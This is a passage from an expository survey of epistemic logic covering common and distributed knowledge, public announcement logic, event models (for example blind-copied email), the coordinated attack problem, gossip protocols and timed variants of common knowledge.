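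Halpern and Moses published the first completeness proofs for these systems in 1992. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the main idea was already in Dexter Kozen and Rohit Parikh's 1981 proof for a logic of computer programs.

Kripke models are not always enough once the language can also express "for every x". Under the Barcan formula for knowledge, an agent who knows of each thing that it has some property also knows that everything has it. *Neighborhood and algebraic models for predicate modal logics with ω-rules* (2025) removes this formula from a logic of common knowledge and makes one other change. The resulting logic is not complete for any class of Kripke models, but it is complete for neighbourhood models, which specify directly which events an agent knows. The earlier example with the state ∞, where agents could not combine infinitely many pieces of knowledge, was a neighbourhood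 model.

### How hard is it to check?

Since a formula that can be true at all can be true in a model of limited size, a computer can in principle decide whether any given formula is valid, meaning true at every state of every model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report how hard this is:

| Agents and axioms | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, K alone or with T | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
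| One agent, S4 (K, T and 4) | PSPACE-complete | no change |
| One agent, S5 or KD45 (K, D, 4 and 5) | co-NP-complete | no change |
| Two or more agents, any of these systems | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case a small model where the formula is false. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class.

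In S5 with one agent, K K p is equivalent to K p, and K ¬K p to ¬K p, so we can rewrite every formula without nested knowledge operators. With several agents, we cannot simplify formulas such as K_1 K_2 K_1 p this way. The common knowledge operator C also adds nothing for a single agent when axiom 4 holds, because every world reachable in several steps is then reachable in one.

Some EXPTIME problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so the same is true of deciding validity for two or more agents with C. Nobody has proved that any PSPACE problem lacks a polynomial-time solution. These results concern the worst case, and programs can still be useful on the formulas that come up in practice.

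Checking whether a formula is true in a given finite model is much easier. A program labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts. For formulas with K_i, this takes time at most proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. Checking C is also manageable, since one search finds every state from which a chain leads to a state where p is false. But models can be very large. The muddy children puzzle needs 2^n states for n children, which is more than a million states for twenty children.

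### When belief replaces knowledge

People can believe falsehoods, so logicians who study belief usually replace axiom T with D, which means only that nobody believes both p and ¬p. Together with axioms 4 and 5, this gives KD45. C then stands for common belief, and the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule stay the same.

The definition of C counts only chains of at least one step, because common belief can be false. If chains of zero steps also counted, C p would imply p.

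Common belief also lacks negative introspection, even if every individual has it. For common knowledge, ¬C p → C ¬C p is a theorem. Suppose p is not common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Then Ann does not know that p is common knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood. By axiom 5, she knows that she does not know this. She also knows that if p were common knowledge, she would know that it was. So she knows that p is not common knowledge. The same argument applies to Bob, so the induction rule gives C ¬C p.

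The first step of this argument fails for belief. Suppose a shop has closed. Bob knows this, but Ann believes that it is open and that this is common belief between them. We can model the case with two states:

- In state a, the actual one, the shop is closed. Ann considers only b possible, and Bob considers only a possible.
- In state b, the shop is open, and both of them consider only b possible.

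Both agents' beliefs satisfy all the axioms of KD45. At a, it is not common belief that the shop is open, because Bob believes it is closed. But it is common belief at b, the only state Ann considers possible. At a, she therefore wrongly believes that it is common belief, so the lack of common belief cannot itself be common belief. This can happen because a step leads from a to b but none leads back. For knowledge in S5, every step is reversible, so the same things are common knowledge at all states connected by a chain.

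### What a group knows between them

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Alice and Betty, whose daughters are each at the playground or the library. Each girl has promised to call her mother if she is at the playground without the other. Both girls are at the playground, so neither calls. Alice therefore knows that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty knows that if her daughter is there, Alice's is too. Neither mother knows that the girls are in the same place, but they could work it out by combining what they know.

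We write D p for "p is distributed knowledge", not to be confused with axiom D. D p is true at s if p is true at every state that all the agents consider possible at s. Pooling information removes every state that at least one agent can rule out, while a chain for common knowledge may use any state that at least one agent considers possible. For a group of any size,

C p → E p → K_i p → D p,

and in a group of two or more, none of these implications is reversible in general. The logic of D needs the axiom K_i p → D p, together with axioms for D that match those for K_i. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the economist Friedrich Hayek discussed the idea informally in 1945, Risto Hilpinen treated it formally in 1977, and Halpern and Moses later rediscovered it.

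A group cannot always discover its distributed knowledge by talking. In an invented example with four states, a coin has landed heads in states 1 and 3 and tails in states 2 and 4. Ann cannot tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 1. At state 1, Ann can rule out 3 and 4, and Bob can rule out 2 and 3. Only state 1 remains, so it is distributed knowledge that the coin landed heads. But exactly the same formulas built from K_i and C are true at states 1 and 3, and the same holds for states 2 and 4. If Ann and Bob can use only such formulas, nothing they truthfully tell each other will show either of them how the coin landed. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss a similar case and mention that some researchers therefore define distributed knowledge only for models without such duplicate states.

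Common and distributed knowledge can also be combined. Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge*, describes a game in which Bob and Carter share a card that both have seen. Alice looks at it, and in return both of them look at hers. Everyone can see who looks at what. Alice adds to her own knowledge what is common knowledge between Bob and Carter, and each of them adds to his own what Alice knew.

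Shi proved that whatever Alice knows afterwards about the cards is common knowledge between Bob and Carter. Each step in a chain for Bob and Carter now goes to a state that Alice could not rule out before, so the whole chain stays among states consistent with both her old information and the men's original common knowledge. Whatever she has learned is true at all of these states. Shi also gave a complete set of axioms for all such combinations, including common knowledge of what several subgroups know between them.

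### Proofs that a computer can find

A complete list of axioms guarantees that a proof exists, but gives little help in finding it. To search for proofs, logicians prefer sequent calculi, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. The sequent "p, q ⇒ r" means that if p and q are true, so is r. A search starts from the desired conclusion and works backwards. The cut rule makes this hard because it lets a proof go through any intermediate formula, like a lemma, which a program would have to guess. Gentzen showed that in ordinary logic we can always eliminate cuts, leaving a proof built only from parts of its conclusion.

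The induction rule makes this difficult for common knowledge, because it also requires a guess. To show that r implies C q, we may have to find a self-evident condition that follows from r and guarantees that everyone knows q. This condition need not be part of either formula. According to *Nested Sequents* (2010), Luca Alberucci and Gerhard Jäger avoided this problem by replacing the induction rule with an ω-rule, which has infinitely many premises. Their system was complete without cuts, but they showed only indirectly that cuts were unnecessary. *Nested Sequents* gives a step-by-step procedure for removing cuts from proofs in a related system that also has a rule with infinitely many premises. The bibliography of *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010) lists two other papers, one from 2007 on cut-free systems and one from 2009 on eliminating cuts directly.

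Cyclic proofs avoid both the guess and the infinite list of premises. A branch of the proof may end at a sequent that has already appeared below it, as long as the proof makes progress in between. *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) gives the example C p ⇒ C(p ∨ q) for two agents. In its system C p includes p itself, so there are three things to show:

- p ⇒ p ∨ q, which is immediate.
- K_1 C p ⇒ K_1 C(p ∨ q). Removing K_1 from both sides gives C p ⇒ C(p ∨ q), where we began, so this branch returns to the start.
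- K_2 C p ⇒ K_2 C(p ∨ q), which returns to the start in the same way.

This reasoning is sound, although it looks circular. Suppose C p is true and C(p ∨ q) is false at some state. Then some chain leads from that state to one where p ∨ q is false. Each pass around the loop follows one step of the chain, so we eventually reach its last state, where p is true and p ∨ q is false, which is impossible.

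*On structural proof theory of the modal logic K+* (2023) connects these kinds of proof for a logic with one relation and its chains of steps. Writing □A for "A is true after every single step" and □⁺A for "A is true after every chain of steps", it has the rule

from B_0 → □(A ∧ B_1), B_1 → □(A ∧ B_2), B_2 → □(A ∧ B_3), …, infer B_0 → □⁺A.

If all the B's are the same formula, this becomes the induction rule. The paper shows how to eliminate cuts from proofs with infinitely long branches. Ordinary finite proofs correspond to cut-free proofs of this kind that are regular, meaning they contain only finitely many different subtrees.

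### Common knowledge without "true or not true"

Intuitionistic logic treats a statement as true only once somebody has a proof of it, so it does not assume that p ∨ ¬p is always true. Jäger and Michel Marti combined this logic with common knowledge, and Zenger's *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026) extends their work to agents with different powers of introspection.

In Zenger's interpretation, the agents are mathematicians and each state is a stage of research, with the theorems proved so far. Later stages may contain more theorems but never fewer, and a mathematician may not have heard about the newest ones. The models require that any state that a mathematician considers possible at one stage is also one she considered possible at every earlier stage, so research by others never destroys her knowledge. Facts such as "2 is even" are common knowledge.

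The fixed-point principle still holds. For most kinds of agents, the logic also has a typical intuitionistic property: if p ∨ q is valid, then p is valid or q is valid. This property fails for agents who satisfy the S5 conditions. Such an agent considers every later stage possible, and because her relation is symmetric, all the stages fall into one cell. She therefore knows the same things at every stage, so K_i p ∨ ¬K_i p is valid although neither disjunct is. C p ∨ ¬C p is also valid. Zenger calls these agents "hyper-skeptical" because they distrust any theorem proved later.

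Zenger gives complete axioms and cyclic proof systems for each kind of agent, and reduces proof search to a two-player game that a computer can solve. Deciding validity takes at most exponential time in every case. The problem is EXPTIME-complete with the S5 conditions, because the classical logic of common knowledge can be translated into the intuitionistic one.

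## How does a public announcement change what is common knowledge?

The logic described so far covers what people know at a single moment. To describe what happens when somebody speaks, logicians add announcements to the language. Announcing p deletes every state where p is false. According to *Logics of Communication and Change* (van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi, 2006), Stalnaker, Heim and others stated this idea explicitly in the 1970s, and Plaza seems to have been the first to build a logic on it, in 1989. This logic is now called public announcement logic.

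The formula [p]q means that q holds after p is announced. If p is false at a state, [p]q counts as true there, because nobody could truthfully announce p. If p is true, we delete the states where p is false, keep each agent's relation between the remaining states, and check whether q is true in the smaller model.

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are each dealt one of three cards (white, red and blue) and see only their own. There are six possible deals. Alice says, "I am holding white," which rules out four of them. Bob and Carol can tell the remaining two apart by looking at their own cards, but Alice cannot. It is now common knowledge that Alice has the white card, that Bob and Carol know the whole deal, and that Alice doesn't.

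### What makes an announcement public

The model makes four assumptions:

- The announced sentence is true when the speaker says it.
- Everyone hears it, understands it and accepts it.
- All of this is itself common knowledge.
- Nothing else changes. The announcement leaves the other facts as they were, and nobody forgets anything.

The third assumption matters most. An e-mail to colleagues who don't always read their e-mail is not a public announcement in this sense, even if they all happen to read this one. The logic assumes publicity, whereas Lewis's theory is meant to explain it.

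News can become common knowledge even when people hear it separately. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Jane Heal, in which two people separated by a screen repeatedly choose from the same options and win a reward whenever their choices match. Each is told of a match privately, but it is already common knowledge that both are told whenever they match, so the private notice has the same effect as a public one.

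Sometimes we treat these assumptions as true when they are not. For example, a government publishes a new law in a gazette that hardly anyone reads, and the courts treat the law as common knowledge because otherwise any offender could plead ignorance.

### Announcements that make themselves false

Let f be a plain fact, such as that Alice has the white card. Whether f is true at a state does not depend on which other states are in the model. Announcing f removes the states where f is false, so f is true at every remaining state. Every chain of steps therefore ends at a state where f is true, and f is common knowledge.

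This argument fails for sentences about ignorance. Suppose Alice says, "I am holding white, but you don't know it yet." Her sentence is true when she says it, but the announcement leaves only states where she has the white card. Bob and Carol now know that she has it, so the second half of her sentence is now false. Let m be f ∧ ¬K_B f, where K_B stands for Bob's knowledge. Then m is false after every announcement of m. The announcement instead makes it common knowledge that m *was* true.

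Van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare Alice's sentence with one from the philosopher G. E. Moore: "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Moore's sentence is odd even the first time, whereas Alice's is true when she first says it but would be false if she repeated it. The muddy children's answers can also stop being true once they are spoken. When two muddy children both say "I don't know," they learn from each other's answers that they are muddy.

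Announcing p and then q has the same effect as the single announcement p ∧ [p]q. Announcing m twice would therefore amount to announcing m ∧ [m]m, which is a contradiction.

### Translating announcements away

In the language without C, four laws let us replace any formula that contains announcements with an equivalent one that doesn't:

- [p]f ↔ (p → f), for a plain fact f
- [p]¬q ↔ (p → ¬[p]q)
- [p](q ∧ r) ↔ ([p]q ∧ [p]r)
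- [p]K_i q ↔ (p → K_i [p]q)

The fourth law means that, if p is true, agent i will know q after the announcement exactly when i already knows that q will hold after any true announcement of p. For example, [m]K_B f becomes m → K_B [m]f, and then m → K_B(m → f). Since m includes f, this last formula is always true, so Bob does learn Alice's card from her remark.

Each law moves the announcement past one symbol, to a simpler formula. Applying the laws from the innermost announcement outwards eventually removes every announcement. Announcements therefore add nothing to what this language can express, though the translation without them may be exponentially longer than the original. The translation also gives a complete list of axioms, made up of these laws and the axioms for individual knowledge.

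### Why the translation fails for common knowledge

The analogue of the fourth law for common knowledge, that [p]C q is equivalent to p → C[p]q, fails because the chains that determine whether C[p]q is true can pass through states that the announcement deletes.

*The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) proved that no other translation works either. It compared a loop of states with a figure of eight, using one agent and one-way steps. A ring of states gives a similar proof for two agents with ordinary partitions.

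Suppose the possible states form a large ring. Alice cannot tell state 1 from state 2, Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, Alice cannot tell 3 from 4, and so on around the ring. Let p be false at just two states, on opposite sides, and let q be false at just one state, in the middle of the left half. Announcing p deletes the two states where p is false, which cuts the ring in two. Then q is common knowledge in the right half but not in the left, so [p]C q is true on the right and false on the left, apart from the two deleted states.

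No single formula without announcements can express this difference on every such ring. Since chains connect all the states, a formula that starts with C has the same truth value everywhere on the ring. The truth value of a formula that starts with K_i at a state depends only on that state and its neighbour. A formula with at most d nested operators therefore cannot distinguish two states that are both more than d steps from the three special ones. A large enough ring has such a state in each half, and [p]C q is true at one and false at the other.

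### Common knowledge relative to an announcement

Van Benthem and his co-authors restored the translation by adding an operator for *relativised common knowledge*, C(p, q). It is true at a state if q is true at the end of every chain from that state whose steps all lead to states where p is true. If p is a tautology, this is ordinary common knowledge of q. On the ring, C(p, q) is true on the right and false on the left, because these chains cannot cross between the halves.

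The missing law is then

[p]C q ↔ (p → C(p, [p]q)).

A chain in the smaller model is just a chain in the old one that stays among the states where p is true. The translation must also deal with announcements followed by the new operator itself, which requires a more general law:

[p]C(q, r) ↔ (p → C(p ∧ [p]q, [p]r)).

The axioms for the operator C(p, q) are close to those for C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* lists them, including the new fixed-point axiom, C(p, q) ↔ E(p → (q ∧ C(p, q))).

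C(p, q) means roughly that if someone announced p, it would become common knowledge that q had been true *beforehand*. For a plain fact p, C(p, ¬K_B p) can be true, since everyone may learn from the announcement that Bob had not known p. But [p]C ¬K_B p, which concerns what Bob knows after the announcement, is false wherever p is true, because Bob knows p once he hears it.

Van Benthem and colleagues used a formula of this kind to prove that relativised common knowledge can express more than ordinary common knowledge and announcements combined. Announcing p would limit the chains to states where p is true, but it would also end the ignorance that the formula describes.

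The extra expressive power adds little computational difficulty. Deciding validity for relativised common knowledge is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ordinary common knowledge, and checking a formula in a given finite model takes polynomial time, even with announcements. *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge* (Benzmüller and Reiche, 2021) translates the whole system into a form that general-purpose theorem provers can handle, by making the set of surviving states an explicit part of every formula. The provers then solved a version of the muddy children puzzle with four wise men. An earlier encoding had covered common knowledge but had not adequately represented how the men learn from each other's answers.

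According to *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard* (2023), adding an operator for "whatever anyone announces" to the logic makes it so hard to decide whether a formula can be true that no program can do it. This degree of hardness also means that no list of axioms a computer could generate would prove all the valid formulas.

### Events that people see differently

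Much communication is at least partly private. Baltag, Moss and Solecki modelled such communication by treating events the same way as states. An *event model* lists the events that may have happened and specifies which of them each agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, a sentence that must be true for the event to happen.

To update a model, we pair each old state s with each event e whose precondition is true at s. An agent considers the pair (t, f) possible at (s, e) if she considered t possible at s and considers f possible at e. The plain facts at (s, e) are the same as those at s. A public announcement of p is a model with a single event whose precondition is p.

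Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of Alice showing her card to Bob while Carol watches but cannot see which card it is. There are three possible events, one for each card, and only Carol cannot tell them apart. All six deals remain in the model, because each is compatible with one of the events, but Bob can now distinguish them all. It becomes common knowledge that Bob knows the deal, although Carol still does not know it.

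### One message, with and without a hidden copy

Suppose a meeting has moved to Friday. Alice knows this, but Bob and Carol don't know whether it has moved. Alice can e-mail both of them openly, or she can e-mail Bob and blind-copy Carol, so that Bob can't see that Carol was sent the message. Suppose also that everyone reads e-mail as soon as it is sent, and that this is common knowledge.

The open message works like a public announcement. It leaves only the state where the meeting is on Friday, so the day of the meeting is common knowledge among all three.

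For the blind copy we need three events: Alice writes to Bob with a copy to Carol, she writes to Bob alone, or she writes to nobody. Bob cannot tell the first from the second. Carol cannot tell the second from the third, because in both she receives nothing. The first two have the precondition that the meeting is on Friday, and the third has none. The two original states therefore become four:

| State after the update | Bob cannot rule out | Carol cannot rule out |
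|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday, copy to Carol (actual) | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2. Friday, Bob alone | 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3. Friday, no message | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4. Not Friday, no message | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

Alice can tell all four apart. At state 1 everyone knows that the meeting is on Friday, just as after the open message. But Bob cannot rule out state 2, where Carol could not rule out state 4, so Bob does not know that Carol knows. The difference between the two ways of sending the message shows up in what is common knowledge:

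| Who has common knowledge of the Friday meeting? | Open message | Blind copy to Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | yes | yes |
| Alice and Carol | yes | yes |
| Bob and Carol | yes | no |
| All three | yes | no |

According to *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges* (Sietsma and Apt, 2011), the sender and named recipients of an email gain common knowledge of the message. The sender and each blind-copied recipient, separately, also gain common knowledge that this group has common knowledge of the message. For example, if Alice emails Bob and blind-copies Carol, Alice and Carol have common knowledge of what Alice and Bob commonly know, and Bob is unaware of this.

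If Carol now presses "reply all", Bob learns that she received the message, and the news becomes common knowledge among all three. Sietsma and Apt also prove that, in their framework, no combination of ordinary messages has the same effect on people's knowledge as a blind copy.

### When outsiders suspect nothing

In this example, Bob knew that Alice might have sent a blind copy. If this had never occurred to him, he would consider only state 2 possible at state 1. He would then falsely believe that Carol has not heard, so the model would describe belief rather than knowledge.

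Suppose someone then says in front of everyone, "Carol knows about Friday." This deletes state 2, leaving Bob with no state he considers possible. By the definition of belief, he then believes everything, including contradictions. Baltag and colleagues found the same problem in a story where two children confer while a third is asleep. Van Benthem and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of update does not describe how people revise mistaken beliefs. If Bob had allowed for a blind copy, he would have ruled out state 2 and learned that Carol had received one.

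Suspicion is hard to reason about without a model. In another of Baltag and colleagues' stories, the third child wakes to what looks like the middle of a private exchange, and all three can see that she suspects it. The calculation shows that her further suspicion, that one of the others has learned he is dirty, is not common knowledge, although it seems that it should be. As far as she can tell, she may be dirty too, and in that case he would not have learned from the exchange that he is dirty. He would think that his own face might be clean, and that if she saw it clean, she would not suspect him of having learned otherwise.

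Private announcements also add expressive power. Baltag and colleagues found a sentence about the result of a private announcement that no formula in the language of common knowledge and public announcements can express. Van Benthem and colleagues still recovered translation laws for every finite event model by using a richer language, first developed for reasoning about computer programs. This language can describe chains whose steps must meet different conditions, so it can describe a chain of states together with a matching chain of events. For messages that outsiders never suspect, relativised common knowledge is enough. When outsiders know that a message may have been sent, the laws become too complicated to work out by hand, so van Benthem and colleagues used a computer to generate them.

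## Why can messages fail to produce common knowledge?

The logic of public announcements assumes that everyone hears the speaker and that this is common knowledge. People in different places and machines on a network have to send messages instead, which may get lost or arrive late. Computer scientists usually illustrate the difficulty with the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978 and Halpern and Moses later analysed in terms of knowledge.

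Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops overlooking a valley where the enemy waits. If both attack together, they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and the messenger may get lost or be captured. On this night, every messenger gets through. How long will it take the generals to arrange an attack?

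They never manage it. Let p be the fact that General A wants to attack at dawn. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge:

| Message delivered | What its receiver now knows | What its sender does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B: "Let's attack at dawn" | K_B p | whether message 1 arrived |
| 2. B to A: "I got message 1" | K_A K_B p | whether message 2 arrived |
| 3. A to B: "I got message 2" | K_B K_A K_B p | whether message 3 arrived |
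| 4. B to A: "I got message 3" | K_A K_B K_A K_B p | whether message 4 arrived |

After sending the first message, A will not attack, because B would stay in camp if the messenger had not arrived. B therefore sends a reply. But B knows that A is waiting for this reply, so B will not attack without knowing that it arrived, and A has to confirm it. After m deliveries the generals have E^m p, but whoever sent the last message still does not know that it arrived.

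### Why no number of messages is enough

The table shows only that one natural plan fails. To rule out every plan, Halpern and Moses assume that the generals follow fixed rules based only on each general's own clock and the messages he has sent and received. They also assume that the rules never lead one general to attack without the other, and that neither attacks if no message arrives. They then prove by induction on the number of delivered messages that nobody ever attacks.

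We assume that the generals do not attack if no messages are delivered. Now suppose that they never attack after k or fewer deliveries, but that on some night they attack after k + 1, the last of which went from A to B. Suppose also that another night is identical until the enemy captures that messenger and all later ones. A receives the same messages on both nights, so he attacks on both. The rules never let him attack alone, so B attacks too. But only k messages arrived on the second night, which contradicts the assumption that the generals never attack after k or fewer deliveries.

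This result holds because a joint attack requires common knowledge. Whenever both generals attack, each knows that they are both attacking, because under their rules neither ever attacks alone. The joint attack is therefore a self-evident event, which makes it common knowledge when it happens. The muddy children needed only E^k p for a particular k. The generals can reach E^k p for any given k if enough messengers get through, but no finite level is enough for them to attack.

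Real generals would accept a small risk. If the enemy captures each messenger independently with probability 1/10, A can send six at once and attack at dawn regardless. The chance that none arrives is one in a million. Halpern and Moses agree that rules of this kind can make a joint attack very likely. (Common p-belief, which replaces certainty with a high probability at every level, belongs to the same family of ideas.)

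### Everyone has to learn it at the same moment

Halpern and Moses trace the problem to a general property of common knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is. Conversely, since nobody can know a falsehood, the fact is common knowledge if even one member knows that it is.

Suppose a fact is not common knowledge in a group at noon but is one second later. Every member's information must have changed during that second. If one member, Ann, had the same information at both times, she would already have known at noon that the fact was common knowledge, so it would have been common knowledge then. New common knowledge therefore has to reach the whole group at once.

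Unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may fail to arrive, any fact that is common knowledge at a given time would also have been common knowledge then if no message had arrived. The theorem also holds if every message is certain to arrive but there is no limit on how long it may take. Some facts still become common knowledge without messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

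### One second or two

A limit on delivery times does not solve the problem either. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message, and both know that delivery takes either one second or two. Their watches agree, but the message has no timestamp and Bob has no other way to tell when she sent it. She sends it at second 0 and he receives it at second 2.

- **Second 2.** Bob knows that Ann sent the message. Ann knows that he knows, because two seconds have passed.
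- **Second 3.** As far as Bob can tell, the message took only one second, so Ann sent it at second 1 and could not be sure of its arrival until second 3. Only now does he know that she knows that he has it. Ann can work out that he must have reached this point by now, so she knows that he knows that she knows that he has it.
- **Second 4.** Bob allows for Ann having sent the message at second 1, in which case she would have reached her last conclusion only now. He therefore reaches the next level, and she knows that he has.

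Every further second adds two levels, so after a minute they have more than a hundred, but they never have all of them. *Common Knowledge, Regained* opens with a version of this case, adapted from an example by Halpern and Moses in which the message arrives either immediately or after a short, fixed delay.

Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge, however short the delay is. If every message took exactly two seconds, then two seconds after Ann sent hers, it would be common knowledge that she had sent it. Writing the sending time on the message would also produce common knowledge, as long as the sender's and recipient's watches were certain to agree.

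Without such watches, further correspondence does not help. *Common Knowledge, Regained* compares two histories in which Ann and Bob write back and forth. In the first, her messages take one second to arrive and his take two. In the second, the delays are swapped. A round trip takes three seconds either way, so Ann cannot tell the histories apart. Bob has the same experiences in both, but each comes one second later in the second history.

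Suppose some fact first becomes common knowledge at time t in the first history. Ann then knows that it is common knowledge, so she also knows this at time t in the second history, and therefore Bob does too. But Bob's information at time t in the second history is the same as his information at t − 1 in the first. The fact was therefore already common knowledge at t − 1, which contradicts the assumption.

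Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, nothing new can become common knowledge in practical computer networks, because there is always some uncertainty about exactly when a message arrives or a machine starts up. They apply the argument to people too. The muddy children may all hear their father, but each takes a slightly different and uncertain amount of time to understand him. By this reasoning, his announcement never becomes common knowledge, and neither does anything said in a video meeting or a deal that two people seal with a handshake.

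### Telephone calls and gossip

A telephone call avoids the difficulty for the two people on the line, if we treat it as a single event in which both take part. Computer scientists study such calls in gossip protocols. Each agent starts with one secret, and whenever two agents talk, they tell each other all the secrets they know.

Apt and Wojtczak (2017), in *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips*, assume that agents do not notice other people's calls. After two agents talk, it is common knowledge between them that each knows the other's secret. But a group of three or more can have common knowledge only of what is true whatever calls take place. Every call leaves out at least one member of the group, who cannot tell whether it happened, so we can remove the calls one at a time, starting with the last, until none is left. These steps link any sequence of calls to the start, when nobody has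 talked, and so to every other sequence.

Two agents who have never called each other can still learn something about each other's knowledge. Suppose a calls c, then b calls c, and then a calls c again. In the last call, a finds that c has acquired b's secret and no others, so b and c must have talked. From that talk, b learned that a and c had already exchanged secrets. So a knows that b knows that a knows that c has a's secret. Apt and Wojtczak prove that a fourth level is impossible for such facts. For any statement A without a negation, and any two agents a and b who have not called each other, K_a K_b K_a K_b A is equivalent to common knowledge of A, and both hold only if A is always true.

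A gossip protocol may need only a finite level of shared knowledge. In *Everyone Knows that Everyone Knows* (2020), an expert is an agent who knows every secret, and a super expert knows that everyone is an expert. A super expert can stop making and answering calls. Four agents, a, b, c and d, all become experts after the calls ab, cd, ac and bd. Four more calls, ab, ad, bc and cd, make them all super experts, because every pair has then had a call that left both agents experts. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) gives this eight-call sequence as the shortest possible.

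If callers exchange only secrets and do not notice other calls, they cannot get everyone to know that everyone is a super expert. They can go further by also telling each other what they know about others' knowledge. *Simple epistemic planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) gives optimal protocols for reaching any finite depth of shared knowledge on several kinds of network.

### Settling for looser timing

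Real networks do reach agreements and coordinate actions, even though Halpern and Moses proved that they cannot gain common knowledge. Their main explanation is that only exactly simultaneous action requires it. They define three weaker notions for looser kinds of coordination, including the eventual common knowledge described earlier. Each is a greatest fixed point, like common knowledge itself, but with a weaker form of "everyone knows":

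| Notion | When each member knows A | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | at the same moment | act at exactly the same time |
| ε-common knowledge | at some moment within one interval of length ε | act at most ε apart |
| Eventual common knowledge | at some time or other | all act sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | when that member's own clock reads T | all act at T on their own clocks |

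A broadcast gives ε-common knowledge if all the machines receive it within a time interval of length ε. If it is certain to reach them all but may take any length of time, it gives only eventual common knowledge.

To illustrate timestamped common knowledge, suppose Ann's and Bob's watches differ by at most three seconds and messages take at most two seconds to arrive. Ann writes, "I am sending this at 12:00:00 on my watch, and it will reach you by 12:00:05 on both our watches." Each knows she sent it when their own watch reads 12:00:05. If each acts at that reading, they act at most three seconds apart. Halpern and Moses think this notion fits many real systems best, because designers often describe a protocol by phases, such as "the end of phase 2", which different machines reach at slightly different times.

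These notions allow for delay, but they don't solve the generals' problem. Halpern and Moses prove that if messengers may disappear, then under any rules that ever lead to an attack, one general may attack and the other never do so.

However, a lost message can be informative. Suppose two machines with perfectly synchronised clocks each send "OK" every second, and stop as soon as an expected "OK" fails to arrive. If an "OK" is lost, the machine expecting it stops sending, so within a second the other machine also knows that something has gone wrong. The failure is then ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one second.

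The time limits need not be the same for everyone. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) describes a car wash with three robots. One washes the left side of the car in four minutes, another washes the right side in six, and a third dries it. Drying must wait until both sides are clean, but must start within five minutes of the first side being finished, or the water will leave stains. The left robot must therefore start at most three minutes before the right one and at most seven minutes after it. The paper gives each robot its own condition, which refers to the other robots' conditions and the time limits, and solves for all three together as a fixed point. If each robot starts as soon as its condition holds, they finish as early as the constraints allow.

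Halpern and Moses also suggest that people and machines can often act *as if* they had common knowledge. The children can safely assume that they all understood their father at the same instant if nothing they will ever observe could show otherwise. Acting this way can be unsafe when a database records a transaction at several sites. For a short period, some sites may include the transaction while others do not, and a machine that acts during that period may make a mistake.

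### Common knowledge at different times

*Common Knowledge, Regained*, also by Gonczarowski and Moses, changes the definition instead. It objects that nobody knows how far we can rely on "as if", because models that account for small delays sometimes give very different results from models that ignore them.

The new definition assigns each person an event that she always notices when it happens to her. Ann's could be sending a message, and Bob's could be receiving it. A is common knowledge between Ann as she sends and Bob as he receives if both events happen at some time and

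- Ann, as she sends the message, knows A, and so does Bob as he receives it,
- Ann, as she sends it, knows that Bob, as he receives it, will know A, and Bob, as he receives it, knows that Ann knew A as she sent it,
- and so on without end.

The definition doesn't require both parties to know anything at the same moment. It agrees with the traditional definition in models where knowledge doesn't change over time.

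The new sense of common knowledge also has a simple test. Suppose that Ann sends the message only if A is true. Then A is common knowledge in the new sense whenever she sends it, provided that sending and receipt *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. The message that takes one or two seconds passes this test, as does a note that a reliable carrier pigeon delivers after seven or eight hours.

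*Common Knowledge, Regained* applies the definition to a family of games based on the coordinated attack. In one of them, General A must start his attack by period 49 and General B by period 99, and A's messages take 50 or 51 periods. A learns at the outset whether conditions are favourable. The best plan is for A to send B the news at once, and for each general to attack if he gets good news. A must commit himself before B has heard anything, so they are far from having common knowledge in the traditional sense. In other games the best plan requires B to reply, or to send an unrelated "I'm alive!" message. If a failed attack is infinitely bad, then in the best equilibrium of all these games each general attacks as soon as he has his part of the new common knowledge that conditions are favourable and that both can still start in time.

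This partly solves the problem and partly replaces it with a different one. The impossibility theorem still holds, and so does its consequence for simultaneous action. If the generals had to attack at the same instant, with no common clock and a messenger who might take one hour or two, they would still fail, even though the messenger's news would be common knowledge in the new sense. The new games avoid this because each general only has to meet a deadline.

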